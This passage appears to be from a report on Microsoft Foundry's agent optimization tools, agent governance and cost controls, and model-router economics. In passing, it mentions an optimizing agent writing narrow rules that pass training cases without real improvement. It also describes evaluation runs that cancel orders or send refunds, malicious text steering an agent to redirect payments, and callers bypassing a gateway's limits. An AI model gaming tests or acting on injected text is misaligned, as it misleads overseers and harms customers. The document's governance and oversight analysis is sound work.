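A recorded failure may not happen again even if the agent is unchanged. Model output varies, the data behind a tool may have changed, and the simulated user may behave differently from the real one. Without a baseline run, failures that would have disappeared anyway could look like the optimizer's fixes.

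Suppose Insights links 20 conversations to the eligibility mistake. Foundry replays them with the unchanged agent, which repeats the mistake in 12 and handles the other eight correctly. A candidate then handles 15 correctly. Compared with the historical record, it appears to have fixed 15 failures, but the unchanged agent already got eight right, so the real improvement is seven.

Microsoft bases the comparison on the failures that recur in the baseline run and that the evaluator can score. If none recur, there is nothing to improve. This rule removes stale cases, but a single baseline run is a weak filter when mistakes are partly random. Suppose the agent makes the mistake 60% of the time in each of the 20 conversations. On average, it will fail 12 of them in the baseline run. A candidate that changes nothing would then get about five of those 12 right on the next attempt, because the agent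 succeeds 40% of the time.

A team can check for this by running the unchanged agent several times. If it also "fixes" five of the 12, the candidate has to fix clearly more than five.

### What independent cases add

The validation group tests whether a change works beyond the conversations it was based on. If every training case concerned express delivery, the optimizer might write an instruction to check eligibility before changing an order to express delivery. That rule would pass every training case but fail when a customer wanted to change an address.

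*The search relevance factory* (Turnbull, 2026) describes the same problem in search engines. A coding agent asked to improve results may add a special rule for any query containing the word "shoe". The rule helps with the shoe queries in the training set but doesn't improve search in general. Turnbull responded by controlling which test cases the agent could see.

When Foundry can't form independent groups, it may use the same failures to develop and test the fix, and it reports that it has done so. The test can still show whether the agent behaves better in those conversations, but it gives no evidence about new ones. Microsoft warns developers not to read "evaluated" as "independently tested". Rare but serious failures, with perhaps three recorded cases each, are the most likely to lack a validation group.

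Even with a proper split, both groups come from the same recorded problem and probably from the same period, so neither contains the new kinds of requests that customers will make later. When many candidates are compared, the best validation score may also be partly due to luck. Microsoft's guide to releases therefore adds a set of regression tests (tests that old functions still work), which the optimizer doesn't use during its search.

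In a study by researchers from Amazon and two German universities, language models improved agent harnesses on a set of interactive games, but the gains did not reliably carry over to unfamiliar games. EconoTimes' *AI Models Improved Agent Harnesses but Not Reliably on Unfamiliar Games* (2026) reports an average gain of 2.80 points on games held back from development, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.44 to 7.35, so the true effect could be zero. Customer service varies less than a collection of different games, so a company's improvements may carry over better, but it needs to test them on separate cases to find out.

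### Skill Optimization and the $33 order

Insights Optimization edits what the agent already has, while Skill Optimization writes a skill, a plain file of instructions for one kind of task. The agent normally sees only a short description of each skill and loads the full text when a task requires it, so a long procedure for cancellations doesn't take up space in conversations about other things.

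Komma, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain the tool in *Learning agent skills from production traces* with a real case from a retail support agent. A customer wanted to cancel a $33.00 order placed four hours earlier. The agent said cancellation was free and promised a full refund. Company policy sets a $5 fee after two hours, so the refund should have been $28.00. The response time was normal and the logs showed no errors, but other traces from the same week contained the same mistake.

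The agent already had the policy in its system prompt but needed a clearer procedure for applying it. The tool produces this procedure in three stages.

First, it samples recent traces and labels each as acceptable or in need of improvement. A model compares a trace with others from the batch that had the opposite outcome and writes a lesson, which it must support with quotations from the trace. The program drops any quotation it can't find in the trace, and drops the lesson if no quotations remain.

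Next, a planning model compares all the lessons with the agent's current skills and looks for the smallest change that would correct the pattern. It may update one of those skills or create a new one. Finally, the tool writes the text, which in Microsoft's example is a section on cancellation requests. That section might have the agent compare the order's age with the two-hour limit and subtract any fee before promising a refund.

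If the team has set up evaluation, Foundry scores the new skill against the current agent on traces that weren't used to write the skill. Foundry also runs quality checks and a security scan on every candidate skill. It saves an accepted skill as a version that nobody can edit, but a developer has to attach it to the agent.

A refund tool may fix this mistake better than a skill would. The refund depends on a time, a price and a fixed fee, so an ordinary program could calculate it correctly every time the agent used it. Better instructions should make the agent apply the policy more often, but not necessarily every time. Skills make more sense for work that is hard to reduce to fixed rules, such as deciding which questions to ask before escalating a complaint.

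Other Microsoft research supports treating skills as something to train. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and changes only its skill file, with some of the discipline that engineers apply to training a model. It reports consistent gains across 52 test settings. It also warns that skills written without this discipline tend to grow longer with each revision, and that a sensible-looking edit can make the agent worse.

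### What Microsoft measured

Komma and colleagues tested Skill Optimization on internal benchmarks modelled on common company tasks. The learned skills raised the agents' scores by 9.2 points on average and by up to 19.9. The agents had not seen the test questions before, so this is better evidence than improvement on the training cases would be. But Microsoft designed both the tool and the benchmarks, and an agent with messier tools or policies might gain less.

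They also examined how well Skill Optimization works for a team without its own evaluator, in which case the tool generates a rubric. The rubric pointed in the right direction in 31 of 35 runs, which presumably means it correctly showed whether the agent had improved.

That count is hard to interpret without knowing how often the skills helped. If they improved the agent in 31 of the 35 runs, a rubric that always reported an improvement would also have been right 31 times. A team mainly needs the rubric to catch skills that make an agent worse, and the total doesn't show how many of those it caught. A team also learns little from a correct direction about whether the gain is large enough to justify a release.

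The post builds on two earlier tests of Agent Optimizer. In both, Microsoft supplied a dataset and an evaluator, and the optimizer improved the agents' instructions. The AI Wire's *Microsoft's Foundry Agent Optimizer reads failure traces to tune agent configuration* (2026) summarises the first test, which covered six prompt agents running on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A stronger model read the traces of failed runs and suggested changes.

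All six agents improved, including a retail agent that called tools during the test. The gains ranged from 6.7 percentage points, for an agent that classified the sentiment of text, to 17.5, for a tax assistant scored by a rubric-based judge. The optimizer mostly added concrete rules to address the failures it had found.

Microsoft ran each test once on a small dataset and described the size of the gains as a rough guide. On a set of 60 questions, for example, 6.7 points would be four answers. The agreement among all six agents is more convincing than any single figure. Still, gpt-4o-mini is a weak model by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model may need less detailed instructions, which would leave the optimizer less to correct.

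The second test used harder agents. In both tests, people still had to build a labelled dataset and a reliable evaluator, which is often harder for a team than rewriting a prompt. Skill Optimization is meant to reduce that work, but it relies more on a rubric that a model wrote.

### The search for cheaper configurations

The optimizer can also search for a cheaper configuration that still meets the customer's standard of quality, a function in preview since Ignite. Customers could already compare models in June, with the token cost of each candidate shown beside its score.

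The customer has to set that standard first. In Microsoft's guide, a candidate meant to lower costs must stay above a minimum quality score, pass every critical check and respond quickly enough. The critical checks matter because an average score can hide a serious fault. An agent could score 92% and still occasionally refund the wrong customer.

Suppose a company sets the minimum at 88% and tests three configurations, with these invented results:

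| Configuration | Quality score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Current model and instructions | 90% | $0.20 |
| Smaller model, same instructions | 83% | $0.05 |
| Smaller model, revised instructions | 89% | $0.06 |

Swapping only the model would fail. With clearer instructions, the smaller model meets the standard and saves 14 cents per task, even though the longer instructions cost an extra cent, so it helps to search for the model and the instructions together. The model router can send individual requests to cheaper models but doesn't rewrite the agent's instructions to suit them.

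The search would cost $62 for 200 test tasks run through all three configurations, before any charge for evaluators. The company would recover that after about 440 tasks. A busy support agent might handle that many in a morning, but an agent that prepares a monthly report would never reach that number.

Microsoft researcher Dibia makes the same point about cost in the talk *Agents That Improve Over Time*. The optimizer may need only a few calls to write new instructions, but evaluation has to run the agent many times. Agent Optimizer reduces these runs by trying each candidate on a small batch of cases and giving the full test only to promising ones, according to The AI Wire. It also keeps several candidates that do well on different cases, so an idea that solves one difficult problem can be kept even if its average score is mediocre. For prompt agents, Microsoft shows a cost estimate before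 the run.

### Programmed Training

Programmed Training adjusts the model's weights, which the tools described so far don't change. The customer writes the training loop, which is the program that gives the model examples or tasks, measures the results and updates the weights. Foundry supplies and runs the graphics processors.

This suits a company with enough data and the expertise to decide how training should work. An insurer might have years of claims that specialists have assessed, and want a small model to learn patterns in them that are hard to put into words. A written skill can include the rule that water damage needs a plumber's report, but a model may need thousands of examples to learn which reports look suspicious.

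Microsoft presents training as a way for customers to turn their own data and feedback into models built for their business. Training is the most direct way to get a task-specific model in Foundry, and the most demanding. Dibia thinks most teams should work on instructions, tools and skills before changing the model or its harness.

Easier maintenance is one reason to follow that advice. A developer can read a skill, delete a bad sentence and try the same file with another model. Developers can't inspect a change to a model's weights this way, and the company may have to repeat the training when it moves to a newer base model.

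### Tests that change real data

The agent uses its tools during evaluation, so a test can change the systems behind them. Microsoft warns that this can happen even if the team adopts none of the candidates. For example, the agent may cancel an order, send an email or create a refund while the optimizer is testing a sentence in the instructions.

The danger is greatest for the failures that most need fixing. In the eligibility example, each scenario exists because the agent once changed an order without checking eligibility. If Foundry runs 25 such scenarios with the unchanged agent and four candidates, the mistake could happen again in any of 125 runs. A simulated user may repeat the original customer's order number. Evaluation can also run up charges for outside services and use up their rate limits, leaving less capacity for real customers.

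An agent in a sandbox can still change the live order database if it has write access. The team needs to give it separate test data or read-only access. Microsoft leaves customers to set up the isolated tool environment, so a company shouldn't assume that starting a run in Foundry creates one.

Prompt agents can call functions that run in the customer's own program, outside Foundry. In August, Microsoft said the optimizer could improve the descriptions of these functions but could not evaluate their execution. That avoids some side effects, but a good score may show only that the agent chose the right function, not that the whole task worked.

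### Wrong rubrics and wrong diagnoses

A rubric can reward the wrong behaviour. If it scores only whether the agent answered politely, confirmed the cancellation and stated a refund, the promise of $33 would pass. The optimizer might then make the agent more likely to give clear, friendly answers that are wrong. Microsoft acknowledges that neither of its two evaluators necessarily measures the business result, and says they can't replace a reliable check that the task succeeded. For refunds, that check could simply compare the promised amount with the amount in the accounting system.

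Human annotation addresses the same weakness. An employee who knows the fee policy can mark the $33 answer as wrong and add the case to the test set. The team can then check whether the rubric's scores match its experts' judgments before using the rubric on thousands of conversations. The team also needs to keep the rubric the same during a comparison, since a change to the grading can change the scores even if the agent behaves the same.

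Insights can also misidentify the cause of a real recurring pattern, since an AI model writes each finding. For example, the agent may go ahead without an answer because the eligibility service often times out, which new instructions can't fix. Microsoft therefore tells teams to rule out tool failures, a change in the mix of requests and changes to the evaluator before they run the optimizer.

The quotation rule in Skill Optimization can stop a model from inventing evidence, but the model can still draw a bad lesson from a genuine quotation. For example, a customer might write that another employee always waives the fee. If the model treated that claim as company policy, the lesson would pass the test because the quoted words are in the trace. A security scan might also miss the error, because the resulting instruction would look like an ordinary business rule.

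### What a person approves

Agent Optimizer never changes a production agent on its own. A developer must promote a new version of a prompt agent or redeploy a hosted one, and must attach any new skill. If a skill turns out badly, the developer can return to the previous version.

Approval works best when the reviewer looks beyond the overall score. Microsoft lets developers see which of the selected problems improved and what the new instructions contain. The reviewer should also check whether the validation cases were independent and read some conversations in which the candidate did worse. Skill Optimization tends to make short, specific edits, which are easier to judge than a rewritten prompt.

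Microsoft's guide describes further controls for companies that update agents on a schedule. The system can start a run and prepare the change automatically, but an engineer then reviews the change, which must pass regression tests before it can proceed. The new version first receives a small share of real sessions, so a fault the tests missed affects fewer customers. The company has to build parts of this itself, including the release rules and the traffic split.

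The approval rule covers only adoption. Nobody approves each tool call during evaluation, so the test environment needs its own restrictions. The rule also does not apply to changes in the model router's pool, which can alter an agent's behaviour without creating a new version to approve.

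## November 2026: central control of agents and spending

An IT department may be responsible for hundreds of agents that other teams built. It has to know which agents exist, give each an identity and limited access, watch their behaviour, block forbidden actions, cap spending and stop an agent that goes wrong. Microsoft divides these tasks among several products.

Agent 365 is the central inventory of agents. Microsoft announced it at Ignite 2025 and made it generally available on 1 May 2026. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) gives its three aims as observe, govern and secure. Entra manages identities and permissions, Defender handles security threats, and Purview protects and audits data. Foundry has its own views for the teams that run agents there. In an overview of Foundry governance, Microsoft (2026) warns that the services a company can connect to Foundry "aren't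 interchangeable control planes".

The table combines that overview with Microsoft's other Ignite announcements. The licence details come from Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026) and AI Tool Briefing's *Microsoft Agent 365 GA* (2026).

| Product | Main job | Announced at Ignite 2026 | Licence cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 365 | Listing and managing agents across platforms | Identities for agents on more outside platforms; a shared view of agent risk (both in preview) | $15 per user per month at the May launch, or part of Microsoft 365 E7 |
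| Entra | Identities and permissions | Temporary privileged access for agents; access-policy templates (both in preview) | No separate price known |
| Defender | Finding and investigating threats | Discovery of agents on employees' computers (generally available) | Discovery needs Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 |
| Purview | Audit and data protection | The shared view of agent risk (preview) | No separate price known |
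| Foundry's Fleet and Operations views | Activity, errors and cost across Foundry projects | Both views, in public preview | No separate price known |

### Finding the agents

Organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since its launch, according to Microsoft (2026). That figure doesn't measure how many of the agents do regular work or how closely anyone supervises them.

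Registration can be largely automatic. After an administrator connects a supported platform, such as Salesforce Agentforce or Amazon Bedrock, Agent 365 copies that platform's agents into its registry without changing their code. Each entry shows where the agent came from, who owns it and which tools it uses. For some platforms, it also shows what users asked the agent to do and whether it succeeded.

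Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find because no central platform lists them, so Defender's discovery function matters. Fleet covers only Foundry. It initially covers a whole Azure subscription (the unit in which a company manages and pays for cloud services), but an administrator can narrow it to one project.

Some of this information doesn't require an Agent 365 licence. Digital Matters notes that companies with qualifying Microsoft 365 subscriptions can already see the active users, sessions and run times of agents built on Microsoft platforms.

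### Agents that run outside Foundry

A company can also register an agent that runs on its own servers or in another cloud. Microsoft's *Register an agent that runs outside Foundry, find production issues with Insights* (2026) describes the procedure, which is generally available:

1. The developer adds code that sends the agent's traces to Application Insights, an Azure service that stores records of running programs. The traces must follow OpenTelemetry, an open standard, and include an ID for the agent.
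2. The developer registers the agent in Foundry under the same ID.
3. The developer sends a few requests and checks that their traces appear, which usually takes a few minutes.

Foundry can then show the steps of each run, including model calls, messages, and tool inputs and outputs, if the traces record them. It can also score new traces continuously and search them for recurring problems.

However, registration does not put Foundry between the agent and its users. Suppose a manufacturer runs a purchasing agent on its own servers, and the agent orders 5,000 valves instead of 500. Staff can find the mistake in the trace, but Foundry can't prevent the order because it receives the trace only afterwards. Foundry also has no access to the agent's code. If the agent stops sending traces, it can keep placing orders that don't appear in Foundry.

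The manufacturer can still limit or remove the outside agent's access to a model deployed in Foundry, but it can't do this through Foundry for a model bought elsewhere.

Observation also creates a privacy risk. An evaluator can't judge an answer without its text, so the traces have to include prompts and replies. In this example, they would contain suppliers' confidential prices. In its tracing documentation, Microsoft recommends turning off content recording in production unless a company needs it. A company that turns it on should first decide who may read the records and how long to keep them.

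### Identity and limited access

Foundry gives each of its agents an Entra identity, so administrators can manage and audit an agent much as they would an employee's account. The agent can use its own permissions or act on behalf of the signed-in user.

Both arrangements have risks. If the purchasing agent uses its own permissions, a warehouse worker might get it to place an order the worker isn't authorized to place. If it borrows the user's permissions, the worker can't do this, but the agent gains much wider access when a finance director uses it. In either case, the company has to keep the permissions narrow.

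At Ignite, Microsoft extended Entra identities to more agents built on other platforms, including Google Vertex AI, Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, OpenAI and SAP. It expected to complete the rollout in December. Administrators can use these identities to apply supported access rules, assess risk and revoke access, though the available functions vary by platform.

Microsoft (2026) also extended Entra's Privileged Identity Management to agents, in preview. This service grants powerful rights only for as long as a task needs them. For instance, the purchasing agent could have permission to change supplier records for one hour during a quarterly update. If malicious text misled the agent after that hour, the agent could not redirect payments by editing a supplier's bank details.

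A second preview simplifies Conditional Access, which sets the rules for access in Entra. Administrators can define a policy once and apply it to both people and agents, and the preview includes templates for agents. This should reduce gaps between policies, but a badly chosen policy would affect more identities at once.

### Watching behaviour

Operations shows how often agents run, how long they take, how many errors occur and how evaluators rate the results. It would show a jump in errors after an update, but it might not show that an order went to the wrong supplier if the purchasing system accepted it.

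If the purchasing agent sent a confidential price list to a supplier, Purview would help establish which data had left the company, and Defender would help investigate whether an attacker had caused the leak. Purview can also prevent some data losses, but only in supported situations. Foundry's Compliance view brings together Defender's recommendations, Purview's findings and the company's own policies.

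The new risk view is meant to give these teams the same information. It combines signals about an agent into one continuously updated assessment, shown in Defender, Purview, Entra and the Microsoft 365 admin centre. There are no known figures yet for how often the assessment correctly identifies a dangerous agent, so a company has little basis for letting a low rating replace its own checks.

### Rules at deployment and rules for each request

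Azure Policy checks how people set up cloud resources, while a gateway controls how applications use them. In *From Azure Policy to APIM*, Thornton (2026) calls the first resource governance and the second runtime governance.

In Foundry, a company can use Azure Policy to decide which models its teams may deploy, what kinds of agents they may create and which packaged programs a hosted agent may run. It can also restrict tools by type and address. If the manufacturer has approved two models, its developers can't deploy a third. But the policy doesn't limit how many requests an approved model receives, or block a request to order the wrong valves.

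Azure AI Gateway sits between applications and the models or tools they call. It checks who is calling and applies limits before passing on each request. It supports models from several providers and tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The gateway was still in preview in October, according to Microsoft's *Migrate from the AI Gateway SKU to AI Gateway resource type (preview)* (2026), and became generally available at Ignite.

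InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026) reports that the first 10,000 requests per gateway each month are free and that paid billing starts on 1 January 2027. Agents could use up the free requests quickly, since each developer request in Zhu and colleagues' data led to an average of 19.6 model and tool calls. If every call went through the gateway and counted as one request, the free tier would cover about 510 developer requests a month.

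Limiting requests is a poor substitute for limiting tokens. *APIM Policy Patterns for AI Governance* (Thornton, 2026) recommends doing both, because request rate shows how often an application calls a model but not how much capacity it uses. An application that makes 100 requests per minute uses 50,000 tokens per minute if each request is 500 tokens long, but about 12 million if each is as long as the median call in Zhu and colleagues' data.

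Foundry's existing guardrails detect and reduce risks in what users write, what models answer and what agents do. Guardrails with custom rules are still in private preview, according to Brady, so most companies can't use them yet. The manufacturer might want such a rule to prevent agents from showing one supplier another's quote, but a limit on order size belongs in the purchasing system.

### A gateway that callers can avoid

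The best outside evidence about the gateway comes from *A closer look at Microsoft Foundry AI Gateway* (Rios, 2026). Rios, an architect at the insurer Howden, deployed the gateway and connected it to a Foundry model. A caller with the necessary permission could still call the model directly and avoid the gateway's limits, although Rios had understood from the documentation that the connection would block direct calls to Foundry.

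He suggests two ways to close the gap. A company can take Foundry off the public internet and connect the gateway through a private network, but the gateway's private networking is still in preview. Or it can turn off Foundry's access keys, let only the gateway's identity call the models and remove that permission from the applications. The second method does not need the preview feature, but someone has to check for applications that may still inherit the permission from elsewhere.

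The gateway can still stop a faulty application from using too much, provided the application follows the intended route. To limit a malicious agent or a developer in a hurry, the company also needs to close the direct route.

It is still unclear, as it was in August, how automatic model selection in AI Gateway fits with these rules. Applications request a model from the gateway by its alias, a stable name that an administrator can point to a different model. The model router instead chooses a model for each request. If automatic selection happens before the gateway checks permissions, it may choose a model that the caller isn't allowed to use. A spending limit also has to use the price of the model that finally answers.

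Azure Policy may not solve this problem either, because the router's Auto option requires no deployment by the customer, so a policy that checks deployments may not cover it. Until Microsoft's rules for this case are clear, a regulated company would be safer using aliases that each point to one approved model.

### Capping spending

Microsoft (2026) reports in a guide to managing Foundry costs that customers told it "nothing stops a runaway agent until the invoice shows up". Microsoft responded with cost controls that track spending or tokens as requests run. Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026) says the controls are in public preview and does not recommend them for production.

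An administrator sets a budget and chooses which projects, models, agents or hosted-agent sessions it covers. The budget resets every day, week or month. When spending reaches chosen thresholds, Foundry sends an alert or blocks new requests. The administrator also decides whether agents share the budget. With a daily limit of $40, five agents can spend $40 a day in total if they share it, or $200 if each has its own.

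Suppose the purchasing agent runs in Foundry and normally uses $20 of model time a day. The manufacturer gives it a daily budget of $40, with an alert at 80% and a block at 100%. One afternoon, after the agent has spent $10, a fault makes it request the same quote repeatedly, costing $1 a minute. Foundry sends the alert after 22 minutes and blocks further requests after 30. Without a limit, the loop could run for another 16 hours overnight and cost about $960 more.

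The request that crosses the limit may still finish, so the total can be slightly above $40. Foundry estimates spending from a snapshot of the customer's prices and, during the preview, doesn't correct the total against the actual bill. Microsoft expects the estimate to be a little high, which would trigger the block early.

A hard limit can stop useful work too. In Microsoft's demonstration, a fictional bank's new version of a fraud agent raises the cost per case from about 10 cents to 40, although the analysts notice no difference in quality. If the bank handled 1,000 cases a day and had set a daily limit of $150, the new version would reach the limit after 375 cases and leave 625 waiting. An early alert would give the bank time to find the cause or raise the limit.

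AI Gateway can separately limit each caller's estimated spending. Rios considered this its clearest advantage over API Management, Azure's older gateway service, which can limit tokens and requests but not spending. The gateway's limit can cover models from other providers, but only for traffic that passes through it. Foundry checks its own cost controls when a request arrives, so they should also apply to callers who bypass the gateway.

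Neither limit covers the money an agent spends on the company's behalf. The purchasing agent could place $50,000 of mistaken orders while using $2 of model time.

### From registration to shutdown

If the manufacturer used every relevant tool for its Foundry agent, its controls would look like this in late November 2026. "Available" includes functions that Microsoft describes without a preview label.

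| Step | Tool | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the model before deployment | Azure Policy | Available |
| List the agent in the company's inventory | Agent 365 | Available |
| Give it an identity of its own | Entra, through Foundry | Available |
| Let it change supplier records for one hour | Entra Privileged Identity Management | Preview |
| Watch its activity and errors | Fleet and Operations | Preview |
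| Limit its tokens | AI Gateway | Available; private networking in preview |
| Apply the company's own content rules | Guardrails with custom rules | Private preview |
| Block model use at $40 a day | Foundry cost controls | Preview |
| Revoke its access | Entra | Available |
| Interrupt an order already in progress | None known | Missing, as far as is known |

In October, Nadella proposed a standard for judging the last two steps. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026) reports that he argued an advanced model is like a powerful insider who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants an authorised person to be able to stop the model at any time, even mid-task.

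Microsoft's tools meet the first half of this standard reasonably well. A company can now give an agent a named account, limited rights and some supervision, as it would a powerful employee. It can also restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer without locking out the employee, a function Microsoft announced at Ignite.

The ability to stop a task is much less certain. Revoking an agent's identity should prevent it from getting new access, but doesn't necessarily stop the program. If the program has already signed in, it may hold an access token that works until it expires. It may also have a supplier's password that Entra doesn't manage.

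A cost control is even less effective for stopping an agent in an emergency. Changes to it can take up to 15 minutes to apply, and in that time the faulty purchasing agent could make another 300 model calls at 5 cents each. Requests also work again when the budget resets, so if nobody repaired the agent overnight, it could resume the loop the next day and spend another $40.

An agent outside Foundry is even harder to stop, because whoever runs its server has to shut it down. To meet Nadella's standard, a company needs to know who that is and rehearse the shutdown. The rehearsal should include a half-finished task, because if an agent stops after placing an order but before recording it, staff may order the same goods again.

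### Overlap, cost and dependence on Microsoft

Some of these products do similar work, so a customer could reasonably wonder why it needs a second gateway. API Management already supported model access, MCP tools and token limits. On 17 November, Microsoft also made its interface for models from several providers generally available (*Generally available*, 2026).

Microsoft says it will put its newest AI functions mainly in AI Gateway and continue to support those in API Management. Rios sees no reason to abandon a working API Management setup, and recommends API Management for companies that need generally available private networking. He expects more new AI functions to go to AI Gateway over time but calls this speculation. If he is right, companies that stay with the older API Management may eventually have to move.

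Spending figures also appear in several places. Foundry has a Cost view and cost controls, the gateway estimates spending per caller, and Azure Cost Management shows the costs that finance departments track. Microsoft says the Foundry view and Cost Management use the same numbers, and it plans to bring them to Agent 365 next. The running totals in the cost controls can still differ from the bill.

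AI Tool Briefing reported in May that Agent 365 cost $15 per user per month, but Digital Matters found no price on the Microsoft pages it checked in November. At $15, licences for 1,000 employees would cost $180,000 a year. Microsoft says Foundry's own identity, access, cost and safety controls don't require Agent 365, Purview or Defender. A company that runs all its agents in Foundry may therefore not need all three products, but one with agents on several platforms has a stronger reason to buy them.

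Concerns about dependence on Microsoft go back to the first version of Agent 365. After Ignite 2025, Virtualization Review's *AI Agents Taking Over the World?* (2026), by an IT consultant with small-business clients, raised concerns about dependence, cost and control. Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches Agent 365, a parade of AI agents at Ignite 2025* (2025) traced Microsoft's strategy to the argument that companies should manage agents by extending the infrastructure they already have. This saves work for a company that already uses Entra and Defender, but it also gives the company more to replace if it leaves Microsoft.

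Microsoft has responded by supporting other companies' agents, now including those from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Customers can build agents wherever they like, but they then govern all of them through Microsoft. A customer that switched to another supplier should be able to move its OpenTelemetry traces fairly easily, but would have to replace its Entra identities, Azure policies and Foundry budgets.

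## Is this a shift to fleets of task-specific models?

Two days after Ignite opened, Smith interpreted Microsoft's announcements as a bet that development teams need "affordable, task-specific AI models" more than frontier performance on every coding job. He called such models "good enough" in his headline.

Others had already argued parts of this. The market research firm IDC (2025) wrote a year earlier that today's best model may not be the best next month, and that the different tasks in an agent's work call for different abilities. In *Microsoft’s MAI Routing Is a Signal for How Model Selection Settles*, Kilo, which sells automatic routing itself, welcomes Microsoft's approach as a sign of where the market is going. Different models lead at coding, planning and debugging on Kilo's leaderboard, so it thinks a model can only be called the best for a particular task.

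This reading combines three claims:

- Cheaper models are good enough for most tasks.
- Companies will run many models, each for its own kind of work.
- Managing those models will become infrastructure work, like running a network or a database.

These claims are less dependent on each other than they seem. A company could find cheap models good enough and still run only two of them. Another company could need budgets, identities and sandboxes for agents that all use one frontier model.

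### The cost of an accepted result

Whether a cheap model is good enough depends partly on what happens when it fails. Someone has to notice the mistake, undo any damage and start again. The price of an attempt doesn't include that work, so a better measure is the average cost of reaching a result the company accepts.

Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds and h the cost of handling a failure. Suppose the agent retries until it succeeds, and each attempt has the same chance regardless of the earlier ones. Call the average total cost E. The company always pays c for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, the company pays h, and it is back at the start with an average of E still to pay:

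E = c + (1 − p)(h + E)

Collecting the E terms gives pE = c + (1 − p)h, and therefore

E = (c + (1 − p)h) / p

In an invented example, a cheap model costs $0.05 per attempt and succeeds 72% of the time, while a frontier model costs $1.00 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time.

| Cost of handling a failure | Accepted result with the cheap model | Accepted result with the frontier model |
|---|---|---|
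| $0 | $0.07 | $1.33 |
| $5 | $2.01 | $3.00 |
| $22.75 | $8.92 | $8.92 |
| $60 | $23.40 | $21.33 |

The cheap model costs less overall if each failure costs less than about $22.75, or 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $90 an hour. Working out why a patch is wrong can easily take longer. But if an automated test catches the mistake and the agent tries again, a failure may cost only a few cents.

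For a cheap model with cost c₁ and success rate p₁, and a stronger one with c₂ and p₂, the break-even cost of a failure is

h = (p₁c₂ − p₂c₁) / (p₂ − p₁)

If the cheap model in the example were free, the break-even would rise only from $22.75 to $24. But if its success rate fell from 72% to 60%, the break-even would drop to $3.75. Once a model is this cheap, its success rate matters more than further price cuts.

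Microsoft's comparison of MAI Code 2 with Claude Opus 5.5 is just as sensitive. If the average benchmark scores stand in for success rates, a failure could cost about $180 before Opus became the better choice. With the scores from SWE-Atlas, where Microsoft's model did worst, the break-even is about $18. (Both figures use the average cost per task, which may not fit SWE-Atlas.)

In practice, retries are rarely independent. A model that gets a codebase wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so the formula underestimates the cost of repeated attempts with the same model. A company can send failed tasks to a stronger model instead, but those tasks may be hard for that model too.

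The cost of a single attempt can also be a poor guide to the total cost. Tomás Hernando Kofman, head of Not Diamond, which sells routing to large companies, said the wrong small model at the wrong time can be expensive because it may take longer to finish the same work (Goldman, 2026, *Why every company wants an AI model router right now*).

### What other companies' routers achieve

Several companies besides Microsoft sell routers and have published results. The coding tool Cursor launched one in July 2026. Cloudflare announced another on 30 September 2026 in *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router*, for applications that send model requests through its gateway. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* is one of several tests of the router in the company's own gateway. Every figure in this table comes from the company that sells the router.

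| Test | Baseline | Saving | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor: three large customers | The same traffic at Opus 4.8 prices | 30–50% | "No decrease" |
| Cloudflare: its own benchmark | Opus 5.5 | About two-thirds | Success rate ten points lower |
| LiteLLM: three Gemini models | The strongest of the three | About 58% | Won 46.8% of comparisons |
| LiteLLM: 21 command-line tasks | Opus 5 | 27% | Each solved 16 |
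| LiteLLM: 8,399 queries from the RouterArena benchmark | A frontier model | 74.5% | 87.3% of the frontier model's |

Other sellers claim smaller savings. *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, lists 20–25% for Factory's router and about 30% for Not Diamond's.

Cursor has also published its cost per commit, which is the closest measure to the cost of an accepted result because developers usually commit only code they are willing to keep. A commit cost $6.76 in Cursor's Intelligence mode and $4.63 in its Balance mode. Data Science Dojo gives Cursor's figure for Opus 4.8 alone as $7.34, so the two modes saved 8% and 37%. The measure leaves out developers' time and any bugs they find later.

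The same router produces much larger savings in Cursor's other reports. In an online test across millions of requests, it cost 60% less than Opus 4.8 with no measured loss of quality. O'Keefe and Volkov later reported in *How Cursor Router chooses the right model for the task* that Intelligence mode achieved higher user satisfaction than Claude Fable at 68% lower cost. The result depends on the mode, the baseline and whether Cursor counts requests or commits, so a buyer who sees only one of these percentages could expect far too much or too little.

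Cloudflare's result looks less favorable to the router once the cost of failures is included. Suppose Opus 5.5 succeeds on 70% of tasks and the router on 60%, at a third of the cost. The break-even cost of a failure is then about 3.7 times the cost of one Opus attempt. If that attempt costs $1, the router loses its advantage if a failure takes more than two and a half minutes of an engineer's time. The router could still suit work that a program can check.

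Cloudflare's router, which is in public beta, uses a classifier to score each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026). InfoQ also reports that practitioners have questioned whether the estimate of stakes stays accurate in a long session. For example, a developer might mention at the start that an agent is working on a payment system. Forty calls later, an instruction to run a short script could look harmless unless the classifier still considers that first message.

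Some of the most impressive savings come from combining routing with other changes, so the figures don't show how much routing itself saved. Cloudflare's *Cutting our inference bill by 68% by being obsessive about optimization* (2026) describes an AI code reviewer whose cost per run had doubled. The company brought the bill down with prompt caching and routing. In the investor Tunguz's paraphrase, Coinbase head Brian Armstrong credits better defaults, routing and caching with halving the company's AI spending while its token use grew.

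### Does the router choose well, or just cheaply?

Any router that sends some requests to cheaper models will save money, even if it picks those requests at random. LiteLLM's Gemini test handles this unusually well by including a shuffled control, which costs the same as the router but assigns models without regard to what each request needs. If the router does no better than the control, its choices add nothing and the saving comes only from the cheaper mix of models.

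LiteLLM tested two routers this way. The semantic router, which routes requests by their meaning, did significantly better than the control, but the rule-based router, which calculates a complexity score, did not. The semantic router got 82 of 90 exact-answer questions right and the rule-based router got 71, at about the same cost. A request that looks complex may be easy for a small model, and a short one may be hard.

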